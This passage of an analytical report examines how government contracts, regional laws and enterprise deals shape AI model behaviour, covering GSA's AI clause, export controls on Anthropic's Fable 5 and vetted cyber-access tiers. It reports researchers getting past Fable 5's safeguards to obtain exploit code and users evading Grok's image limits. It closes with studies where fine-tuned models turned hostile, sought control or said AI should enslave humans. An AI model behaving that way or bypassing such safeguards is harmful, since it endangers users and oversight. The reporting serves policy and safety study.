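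The draft's terms support the Foundation for American Innovation's objection about separate federal products. A federal version would have needed different filters, separately stored data and its own rules on who could see that data. The draft also banned AI components made or controlled by foreign entities. The ban covered even open-source components, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026). A vendor whose commercial product contained a banned component would have had to remove it for all customers or build a version without it.

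### What GSA dropped and what it kept

GSA published a second draft on June 17 and invited comments until August 3. The notice, *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), left open whether GSA would go through formal rulemaking or act more quickly by issuing a deviation, an approved departure from its own purchasing regulation. GSA chose to issue a deviation first, with the final text taking effect on October 19 and formal rulemaking to follow.

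The table compares the three versions on the terms that affect how a model behaves.

| Term | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Banned | Ban removed | No sign that GSA restored the ban |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow both principles | Vendor must ensure that the model follows both | "Reasonable efforts" at factual, objective answers |
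| Government tests | At any time, with the government's own benchmarks | The same, but it must reveal them if it penalises a vendor for bias | Kept, including tests for "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Within seven days of identifying the change | Seven days, with some leeway in emergencies | Within seven days |
| Vendor's liability for removal costs | Reasonable costs, no stated cap | Cap set for each contract | At most 25% of the affected order |

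The "any lawful purpose" licence and the refusal ban were both dropped in June. Jenner & Block explain that the new licence covered only the work described in the contract and the commercially available features needed for it. An agency would therefore get the vendor's ordinary product, including its usual limits.

However, the June draft was stricter on neutrality. It dropped the reference to DEI but required vendors to "ensure" compliance, while the March draft had asked only for commercial efforts. It also listed ways a vendor might introduce bias, including the choice of training data, later training and system prompts. Of the three versions, this one was the most likely to affect the shared weights. A vendor that must guarantee neutral answers without knowing the government's test questions has more reason to work on the model's training than one that only has to make an effort.

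GSA received more than 75 comments on the clause. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that several companies said they could not give such a guarantee. A contractors' coalition wrote that its members "cannot as a general matter guarantee model neutrality". Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform provider responsible for another company's model, which it does not control. Nvidia argued that developers who publish their models for anyone to download could not accept the clause's duties, because they may never see government data or even know that an agency uses their work. It warned that the clause would therefore exclude their models from federal contracts. Some companies said they might look for government work outside GSA's contracts.

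The final text addresses much of this. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the phrase "unbiased AI principles" is mostly gone, along with the language against embedding partisan or ideological judgments. The vendor must instead make reasonable efforts to design, train and configure the model to give factual answers, prioritise accuracy and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. But the government can suspend use of the model at any time, and it kept its right to test for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause apparently leaves the tester to define. EFF's legal director, Corynne McSherry, told Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, that she didn't know exactly what the phrase meant and that it might become a code for views the government dislikes. Trump's order also remains in force, so agencies still have to apply both principles regardless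 of GSA's clause.

The final clause very probably doesn't include the refusal ban. GSA had removed it in June, and Will's detailed account of the final text doesn't mention it. CDT, which had campaigned against the ban, told Will that the scaled-back clause would have "significantly fewer harmful effects". The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting policies and terms of service, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, another alert by Wiley. But without a ban on refusals, an ordinary usage policy, such as one against designing weapons, is much less likely to conflict with the clause.

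The surviving duty to report weakened safeguards is the closest of these rules to an ordinary safety requirement. A vendor that loosens a model's guardrails or its limits on behaviour must tell the government within seven days of identifying the change. Zava (2026) notes in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* that the change may already be live by the time the vendor reports it. Before replacing a model, a vendor must also make reasonable efforts to let agencies try the new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. When a contract ends, the vendor must normally delete any model weights it fine-tuned (trained further) for the government.

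Neither term gives the public anything directly. If a vendor weakens a classifier that serves all its customers, GSA has a right to know, but home subscribers do not. The government tests the system as configured for its own users, so a vendor can pass with settings that nobody else receives.

But other buyers can copy the terms. Zava, who writes about business technology, advises private companies to put the evaluation period, the notice of changes and the right to test in their own contracts. A bank with enough bargaining power could get these terms. A vendor that already writes change notices for GSA would need little extra work to send them to the bank.

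### Did the public models change?

In the autumn of 2025, between Trump's order and OMB's memorandum, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias in their general models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, published in October, describes a test of about 500 questions. They cover 100 topics, each worded in five ways, from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. OpenAI used another model to grade the answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, giving a political opinion as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than one in 10,000 real ChatGPT answers showed any sign of political bias, partly because most people ask about subjects other than politics.

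Anthropic followed in November with *Measuring political bias in Claude*. Anthropic gave each model 1,350 pairs of requests that asked for the same thing from opposite sides, such as an essay for a policy and an essay against it. A grading model then judged whether both requests got equally good help. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, xAI's Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%. The small gaps at the top mean little, because Anthropic designed the test and used its own model as the main grader.

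These tests covered models that the public uses, so any improvement reached everyone. Given the dates, the federal order probably did not play a large role in causing it. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, fifteen days after Trump signed the order, which is far too short a time to train such a model. OpenAI had already told its models to seek the truth without an agenda in the February 2025 version of its Model Spec, which describes how they should behave. Anthropic says that it has trained Claude for even-handedness since early 2024. In April 2025 Meta said that leading models had historically leaned left on debated political topics, and that Llama 4 declined fewer than 2% of questions on such topics, down from 7% for an earlier Llama.

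Political pressure may still have influenced these decisions, because a new administration had taken office in January 2025 and companies could see what it disliked. If so, they acted like the carmakers who added safety features when they expected a law. Customers probably influenced the decisions too. A company that sells a chatbot to hundreds of millions of people loses some of them whenever it seems to take sides, and Google's rivals had seen from its embarrassment in 2024 how quickly that can happen.

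The case is stronger that the purchasing rules influenced what the companies published. Trump's order named evaluations as one way for vendors to comply, and the companies published their two tests 11 and 16 weeks later. The timing is only suggestive, because Anthropic's post doesn't mention the order and both companies had other reasons to defend themselves against charges of bias. Four weeks after Anthropic's post, Vought gave pairs of prompts on political topics as his example of a bias test. He may have taken the idea from Anthropic, although researchers had used such pairs before. If he did, a vendor helped shape the buyer's standard, as Microsoft had with the government's Windows settings.

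Anthropic has kept the policy in its public models. *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. It says that by default Claude should give balanced information on contested questions and generally not volunteer its own opinions on the most divisive ones. The document appeared six weeks after OMB's memorandum, but Anthropic had by then been working on even-handedness for almost two years, so the memorandum can hardly have started that work.

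*Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (May 2025), an independent study from before the order, provides a baseline. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall showed about 10,000 Americans answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see a slant to the left. They saw less slant when the researchers instructed the models to be neutral.

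This second result supports the prediction of separate versions, because it means a few lines of text added for one customer can do at least part of what the order demands. Repeating the survey with newer models would show whether public answers had become more neutral. To find out whether federal purchasing was the reason, researchers would also need to compare companies that want federal contracts with companies that can't get them, such as Chinese developers.

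It's also doubtful that these rules have much to do with safety. The parts of the order about acknowledging uncertainty and getting history right would make a model more reliable for any user. A model that writes equally good essays for both political parties is fairer, but no less likely to help someone build a weapon. A vendor that makes its model refuse fewer political questions is loosening restrictions, which most users may welcome.

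### The White House Accord

The government also sought commitments that weren't tied to its purchases. Six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence the day after GSA posted its final clause, and have since agreed to have internal safety teams and hire outside auditors.

The Accord is voluntary, so an agency can't end a contract when a company breaks the Accord unless the contract contains the same promise. Under M-26-04, agencies are supposed to make the disclosure terms a condition of eligibility and payment, so a vendor that ignores them can lose the contract.

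The Accord's broader reach partly makes up for its weaker enforcement. GSA has the right to test only the system that federal employees use, whereas a company's safety team or auditor can examine the model everyone uses, if the company lets them.

The six companies may have signed the Accord partly under pressure. Four days earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, and all six depend on the government for more than sales, including export licences and permission to build data centres. In early December the deadline for hiring auditors was still weeks away, so it was too early for an audit under the Accord to have changed any model.

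## Regional versions of AI models

A vendor can limit a change for a federal agency to that agency's account, but it can't do this for a whole territory, which has no single account. When a territory's rules differ, AI companies have mostly responded in one of four ways.

| Response | Example | Layer changed | Who received the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold the model | Meta's multimodal Llama models | Licence | Developers based in the EU |
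| Switch off a function by location | Some of Grok's images of real people | Probably filters | Users in places where the images are illegal |
| Offer a local version | ChatGPT for students in Estonia | Probably the system prompt | Users of that version |
| Follow one practice everywhere | Safety frameworks under the EU's code of practice | Testing and company procedures | Potentially every user of the models covered |

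### Meta's European licence

Meta lets developers download its Llama models and run them on their own computers. In July 2024 it was preparing a multimodal Llama, which could work with images as well as text. Axios' *Scoop* (2024) reported that Meta would withhold this model and later multimodal ones from customers in the EU. The company blamed "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". Apple had made a similar announcement a month earlier.

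Meta restricts Llama 4 by region through its licence. People who live in the EU and companies based there get no rights to the multimodal models, but they may use other companies' products that contain them. Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* explains how these terms apply. An American company can build an application on the model, sell it in France and have its own engineers in Paris work on it, but a French company can't build the same application. An engineer who lives in Paris and works for the American company can use the model at work, but not for a personal project at home.

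The weights were therefore the same everywhere, and European consumers could still end up using them. The restriction mainly affected European developers. It did little to protect anyone from the risks the EU's rules address and seems to have been meant to protect Meta.

Meta withheld models more often than its rivals. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a study by the AI governance research centre GovAI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. Compared with the US, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. For Meta alone, the figures were about 26% and 15%.

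GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation. Data protection law was the most common obstacle, especially its limits on training with personal data, and models that handle images, audio or video seemed to be affected more than text models. The decision rule helps explain why vendors kept models out of Europe instead of building a European version. If a company may have pretrained a model on data the law doesn't allow, it can't fix this with a filter, and a second pretraining run makes F (the cost of a separate version) very high. If the company also doesn't know what the regulator will accept, it can't be sure that the second run would comply.

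Vendors can also withhold only part of a product. Europeans waited 71 days for the web application of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-performing model on one index. But developers in Europe could use the model from the day of its American release through its API, which lets other programs send it requests.

Companies now withhold models less often. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld from the EU or the UK in the first five months of 2026. It suggests that regulators have clarified how data protection law applies to these models and that the companies have become better at complying. In August 2026 Meta released Muse Glimmer, a smaller multimodal model that anyone can download. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) notes that the model has an Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence with no exception for Europe.

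### Grok's location limits and the nudification ban

In January 2026 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, was producing sexualised pictures of real women and children for users of X, his social network. X's first fix stopped only free users who asked for such pictures in public replies to Grok. TechSpot, a technology news site, reported that the image-editing tool still worked on X's desktop site and in its app, and that Grok's separate app hadn't changed.

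On January 14, X announced two further limits, according to the German broadcaster DW. It stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothes, for all users, including those who pay. It also stopped users from generating pictures of real people in underwear or bikinis, but only in places where such pictures are illegal, including the UK.

X therefore imposed one restriction on everyone and a closely related one only in certain countries. There is no obvious technical reason for the difference, because a filter that works in the UK would also work in the US. A more likely reason is that L (the loss from giving everyone the change) differed between the two restrictions. The edited photographs had caused an international scandal, which would have continued if X had left that function on anywhere. Generating a picture of a celebrity in a swimsuit, however,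 was legal in many countries, and some of X's customers wanted to do it.

IAPP's *Pressure on Grok mounts after UK speeds up sexual deepfake ban* reports that AI Forensics, a nonprofit, found users could still get around the limits. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation two days before X's announcement and continued it afterwards.

The British government was also planning to ban nudification apps, which make nude images of real people. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the UK Parliament's technology committee, pointed out that the ban seemed to cover only apps built solely for that purpose and might miss a general tool such as Grok. The EU added a broader ban to the AI Act and gave companies until December 2, 2026 to comply (European Commission, *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, 2026).

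The AI Act's new ban covers any AI system that makes child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a provider may still offer an image generator in the EU if the generator has adequate technical safeguards against such material. A general vendor can therefore comply by using a filter, and can turn it on for everyone or only for Europe.

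NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on December 3 that nine of the ten most popular sites built for nudification were still accessible in the EU. For a site like this, L is the entire business, and the risk of a fine may seem small. The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026) reports that 81 members of the European Parliament had warned the week before that Belgium, Austria and Croatia had no proper framework to enforce the ban. The decision rule leaves out the option of ignoring a requirement. A small website can ignore a law, at least for a while, but a vendor that ignores a large customer's purchase conditions risks losing the contract.

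A fine of 7% of turnover would cost general vendors much more. But OpenAI and Google already prohibited sexual images of people who hadn't consented, so the ban may require little of them beyond better filters. In the first days of December it was too early to tell whether any general vendor had tightened its filters, or for which users.

### Local versions of ChatGPT

OpenAI has considered adapting ChatGPT to particular countries. In early 2026 it described a pilot for students in Estonia that takes account of the local curriculum and teaching methods. A system prompt and local documents would be enough for this, so the students could use the same model weights as everyone else.

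OpenAI limits what such a version may change. The weakest rules in its Model Spec are "guidelines", which mostly concern matters such as tone and style. OpenAI says that localisation in its own consumer products should never override any stronger rule. An Estonian ChatGPT could therefore be more formal or use local examples, but it couldn't help a user build a weapon, even if a local partner asked for that.

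OpenAI's policy makes an exception for legal compliance. If a country made certain answers illegal, a local version could leave them out, although OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes it makes because of local law. The policy therefore gives a government more influence as a lawmaker than as a customer. As written, it would have OpenAI refuse a ministry that wanted its citizens to get different answers on a political question but had no law requiring them.

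### Safety frameworks under the EU code

The AI Act also sets duties for developers of general-purpose models, a category that includes foundation models. In July 2025, the Commission published a voluntary code of practice that developers can follow to show they meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed it. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

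Under that chapter, a developer of the most capable models has to write a safety framework. It describes which severe risks, such as help with biological weapons, the company will look for, how it will test for them, how much risk it will accept, and which safeguards it will add as a model becomes more dangerous. The company then reports to the EU's AI Office on how it applied the framework to each model.

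These safety frameworks are hard to confine to Europe, because a developer that tests shared weights learns about the model it sells everywhere. If the results were bad, the developer could still add a classifier only in Europe, but it would then be knowingly selling a riskier product everywhere else. Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google's frameworks apply to their models generally, with no separate version for the rest of the world.

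It is harder to show that the EU caused this. Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023 and Google in May 2024, all before the code existed. That month, 16 companies at a summit in Seoul promised to publish such frameworks, and California law has since required large developers to do so. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a Washington think tank's comparison of state, international and company rules, attributes the broad agreement among these rules to a "complex coevolution" between governments and companies. The code may have made the frameworks more detailed and harder to abandon, but it drew on a practice the leading developers had already adopted worldwide.

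### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. Both products run the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of trusted partners for defending computer systems.

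Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an order. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They had used it to get the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

Lutnick used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. His letter, quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required a licence before Anthropic could provide either model to "any destination worldwide" or to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that the regulations define a foreign person as anyone who isn't a citizen or lawful resident of the United States, or any organisation not incorporated there. Read literally, the order let Anthropic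 serve citizens and lawful residents inside the country without a licence, but not an American in Paris or its own foreign employees in San Francisco.

Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers, including the Americans it could lawfully have served. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) presents this as the only way to ensure compliance. The order took effect immediately, and the company later said that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

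Location is a poor guide to nationality. An internet address may show that two students are in Boston, but not that one is American and the other Canadian. Business customers made the problem worse. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that many requests reach a model through a customer's internal tools or through autonomous agents, without anyone logging in to Claude. A bank in New York may have a single account and staff from dozens of countries. To keep serving it, Anthropic would have needed to know which employee was behind each request, and a mistake could have broken the law.

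Websites that sort visitors for the GDPR have an easier task, because a rough guess at the visitor's country is usually good enough. Anthropic could also quickly switch off the two models named in the order without affecting its others, so Claude Opus 4.8 and the rest stayed available throughout.

The first customers got access back when the government changed who needed a licence. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) describes a second letter, dated June 26, in which Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of named organisations and their foreign employees. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could then use its customer records to check whether an organisation was on the list, instead of asking about the nationality of each person there.

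We can't infer from the two weeks between the letters how long it takes to build such a separation, because Anthropic also had to wait for the government's approval. No one found out how long Anthropic would have needed to check every user's nationality, either. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reported that the government lifted the remaining controls on June 30, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned to users worldwide the next day.

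F therefore depends on how much time the vendor has. With a year, Anthropic could probably have asked customers for proof of nationality and required businesses to vouch for their staff. It had one evening, so it could only use its existing divisions by product and by account. A restriction that takes effect immediately can spread to everyone because the vendor does not yet have a way to confine it.

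### The classifier that every Fable user received

Working with the government, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the behaviour described in Amazon's report, and the classifier stayed in place after the temporary shutdown ended. The company says it stops that specific technique in more than 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 notifies the user and passes the request to Opus 4.8.

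Anthropic applied this classifier to all Fable 5 users in every country. The government objected to the public product, so a looser or stricter version for federal agencies would not have satisfied it. Anthropic could in principle have run the new classifier only for foreign users, but it would have faced the same problem of identifying them.

It's less clear how much the change improved safety. Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. The new classifier also interrupts more harmless coding and debugging work than the old one. Anthropic had an interest in describing the flaw as minor, and the administration thought the company had failed to respond seriously to Amazon's concerns. But even if the flaw was minor, one government's order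 made the model more restricted for all its users.

The order may also make it easier to limit the next one to foreign nationals. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls the order unprecedented, because the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology, is not an export. One customer with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority. But companies can't assume that the courts will rule out such orders, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which of their users are foreign nationals and which of their systems send requests to the affected models. If many customers keep records of this, a vendor that receives a similar order could keep serving American users.

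### Has the AI Act changed products elsewhere?

Much of the debate about the AI Act's influence is about whether other governments will copy it. A commentary from CEPA, a Washington think tank, found that few were doing so. Britain, Japan and Singapore had chosen lighter rules, and South Korea had borrowed the EU's language about risk but not its inspections before launch. This is weak evidence about products, because a vendor can follow European rules in Japan even if Japan has not adopted them.

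The political scientist Ben Crum doubts that companies will apply the EU AI Act's rules outside the EU on a large scale. In *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, Crum (2025) argues that the GDPR dealt with familiar problems such as privacy, whereas nobody yet knows which risks from AI will matter most. He also finds the Act very procedural and open-ended, which makes it less likely to become a global standard. He expects the AI market to be less concentrated than the market for internet platforms, so a few companies' decisions would not set the standard for everyone. He was writing in August 2025, when it was too early to measure the results.

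The argument for an effect on products is largely about cost. CEPA concedes that a few large companies may find it cheaper to build a single version to EU specifications, in which case everyone who builds on their models will get that version. Crum's point about concentration is weaker for foundation models than for the applications built on them, because few companies can afford the largest pretraining runs. Bradford, like Siegmann and Anderljung, has also suggested that customers may prefer AI that meets strict standards.

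GovAI found that the four companies brought all their public releases to Europe on time in early 2026. They would have done so if they were building one product to European standards, but also if the Act required little that they weren't already doing. GovAI found no strong evidence that the Act had caused any delay, but its data end in May 2026, when the EU could not yet enforce the rules for general-purpose models.

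Enforcement began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) explains that chatbots must now tell users they are dealing with AI, and that AI-generated content must carry machine-readable marks. Providers of systems already on the market had until December 2 to add the marks.

These marks may be the requirement in the Act most likely to change products outside Europe. A picture made in Ohio can reach a reader in France, and a vendor that marks every picture doesn't have to guess where each one will end up. But Google was already putting invisible watermarks in AI-generated images in 2023, so finding a mark on an American user's picture wouldn't show that the Act was the reason for it. Researchers would need to compare each vendor's output before and after the deadline, from inside and outside the EU, much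 as they have done with website trackers.

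## Enterprise tiers, vetted access and custom models

Private companies also ask AI vendors for special terms, and together they spend far more than governments do. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*. If a customer's size were enough to spread its requirements to other users, ordinary subscribers should already have many of the protections that companies have negotiated.

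### What businesses can buy

The most common business term concerns training on customer data. Anthropic doesn't train its models on data from its main product for large organisations unless the customer agrees, according to its *Claude Enterprise*. The consumer default was closer to the business one until August 2025, when Anthropic began training on new conversations from its consumer plans unless the user switched this off. Business customers kept their old terms.

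Some businesses can also get zero data retention, which means the vendor doesn't store prompts and answers after processing them. Hospitals and insurers in the United States also need a contract called a business associate agreement before a supplier may handle patient records for them. Anthropic signs these agreements for certain services, but only some configurations of its most capable models qualify, according to its *Covered Models*. Developers can also pay to keep processing in the United States. This adds 10% to the price of Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, which is a rare case of a variant's price being published.

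Other options affect what the model will answer. Google lets developers who build on Gemini adjust filters for harassment, hate speech, sexual content and dangerous content, but not its protections against child abuse material. Microsoft lets business customers make its filters stricter and requires approval to turn them off. Some vendors sell fine-tuning, in which the customer supplies examples and the vendor trains a private copy of the model on them.

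There is no sign that any of these terms has since become the default for consumers. Most are easy to limit to one account, and some, such as those in a hospital's contract, would make little sense for a home user.

### A hundred companies and a retention rule

In June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its most capable models. It would keep all prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who reached the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic explained that a classifier checking one request at a time can miss attacks that involve many requests.

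Many companies, especially in regulated industries, found this hard to accept. Anthropic then worked with more than 100 customers on an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The discussions included a quarter of the Fortune 100 and every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*.

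Under this system, the customer can store the records in its own cloud account, encrypted with its own keys. Anthropic's automated monitoring searches the records for misuse or stolen credentials and alerts the customer's staff, so no Anthropic employee has to read the conversations. The options don't change the model's behaviour or its price per request, although the customer pays its cloud provider for storage.

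Consumers didn't get this alternative. PYMNTS reports that the June retention policy still applies to subscribers without an enterprise account. The decision rule predicts this, because a home subscriber has no security team to receive warnings and usually no cloud account to hold the records. The enterprise customers are worth far more to Anthropic than any one government contract, but even they got a variant rather than a policy change for everyone. Having many such customers mostly helped by spreading the cost of building the variant.

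The compromise may have temporarily weakened monitoring. Until the new system is ready, eligible companies can use Fable with zero retention, so Anthropic presumably can't look for patterns of misuse across their requests.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was testing a system that looks for patterns of misuse and sends the company only a narrow safety signal, not the prompts or answers behind it. A bank that disliked Anthropic's data-log requirement could therefore threaten to switch vendors.

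### Apple's Gemini

Apple is probably the best-known private buyer of a foundation model. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next models on Gemini. Bloomberg had reported two months earlier that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year for a custom version of Gemini. That would be a very large contract for most AI companies, but it is roughly 0.25% of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet.

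The only condition the companies made public concerned hosting and privacy. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, servers that Apple designed so that even its own staff cannot read a user's request. Apple customers would get this protection, but the companies did not promise any change in their statement for people who use Gemini through Google.

Google has a similar system, Private AI Compute, which handles some AI features on its Pixel phones. Google announced it in November 2025, before the agreement with Apple, and nothing public shows that Apple asked for it. Competition with Apple's phones is a simpler explanation. The companies haven't published their contract, so Apple may also have set undisclosed requirements for the model's behaviour.

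### One model sold as Fable and Mythos

Access programmes give vetted users fewer refusals. Anthropic's main example is Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, the two products named in the government's June export order. Their later versions still share weights. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the 5.1 versions as "the same model, but with different levels of safeguards", and its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms the same of the current pair.

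Fable and Mythos differ in their classifiers. At launch in June, Fable's classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions. Mythos users can get answers from the main model in the areas Anthropic has approved them for.

Fable's users lose some performance as a result. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Fable 5.1 scored 55.8% and Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. The newer versions scored much closer together on a test of scientific work, at 74.6% and 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

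Security workers apply through a three-level programme that also covers some of Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, checking vulnerabilities | Authorised break-in tests and writing exploits | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
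| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations | Organisations |
| Limit on users | None by default | 75 | 25 |
| Target time for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, since Anthropic reviews each case with the US government |

At every access level, Anthropic bans extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. A separate programme for life scientists loosens the biology safeguards and leaves the others in place.

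An administrator turns on the looser safeguards for a particular workspace or role. As with export-grade encryption, an attacker may be able to reach the less restricted version. Anthropic reduces the risk by requiring stronger logins and short-lived access keys. At the two higher levels, an organisation that exceeds its user limit loses the special access in all its workspaces until it is back within the limit.

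A second product on the same weights also takes less testing, because it needs new tests of its classifiers but not a full new assessment of the model. In June Anthropic ran its alignment assessment, which looks for behaviour such as deception, on Mythos 5 and inferred that Fable 5 would behave similarly because the underlying model was the same. For the 5.1 release it measured hacking ability with the safeguards off, then paid outside testers to attack Fable's classifiers.

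Turning off classifiers for approved users loosens a product only so far, because the refusals trained into the model's weights remain. Anthropic warns approved users that the model may still refuse some permitted work. A vendor could help them by reducing the trained refusals in the shared model and relying on classifiers to restrict everyone else. The public would then depend more on a single layer of protection. Anthropic doesn't say it has done this, but any vendor whose vetted and ordinary users share a model has an incentive to do it.

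OpenAI used both methods in May 2026. Verified defenders could get GPT-5.5 with classifiers that blocked less of their work. A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to be more permissive, according to *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 2026). In OpenAI's example, a user asks the model to test an exploit on a live website. GPT-5.5 with trusted access offers a defensive check instead, while GPT-5.5-Cyber runs the test. The extra training makes GPT-5.5-Cyber a separate model that needs its own tests, much like Claude Gov.

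### Changes that every Fable user received

Ordinary users have benefited from some changes to the safeguards. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had made its biology classifiers 85% less likely to interrupt harmless questions about basic biology and medicine. It also let all Fable users search for software vulnerabilities, but not write exploits. This change and more precise classifiers cut interruptions from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code by about 60%.

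Anthropic presented these changes as a response to customer feedback. Harmless questions come from all kinds of users, so L (the loss from giving everyone the change) was probably negative. But releasing exploit writing to the public would also help criminals, and Anthropic kept it for vetted users.

The same release included a change that came from a European requirement. In July, Anthropic signed the EU's code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which it says required it to add an invisible watermark to text from models released after August 2. It describes the watermark as part of those models' output and mentions no exception for customers outside Europe, so an American company that uses Fable 5.1 probably produces watermarked text too. Anthropic limits its detection tool to selected organisations, so most users can't yet check for the watermark.

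### What fine-tuning can change by accident

A classifier can block a model's answers but can't teach the model new behavior, so a vendor usually has to fine-tune the model to do that. Experiments support Anthropic's warning that narrow training can have broad effects.

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-known experiment. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code and no warning to the user. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set of questions chosen in advance, the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%.

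The researchers also trained models on secure code, and on the same flawed code with a request explaining that it was for a security class. Neither produced the effect, according to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025). The flawed code alone therefore can't explain the result, and the apparent intention behind the answers seems to matter.

Later work reproduced the effect with other kinds of data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found it after training GPT-4o on incorrect advice. Subtly wrong advice produced slightly more misalignment than obviously absurd advice. This should concern anyone who commissions a custom model, because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors in the training examples.

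Researchers disagree about how common the problem is. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model's weights). *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that training on insecure code lowered alignment scores in all four models it tested (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen). Both Qwen models also have more than 200 billion parameters, so the two results are compatible if larger models are more susceptible. That would be a concern for vendors of leading models, because those models are probably at least that large.

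*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the measured rate of misalignment changes substantially when researchers score identical answers with a different judge or threshold. It also reports that models trained on insecure code tend to seek control and violate privacy, while those trained on bad advice recommend harmful actions. A single score could therefore miss the fault that a particular customer's data caused.

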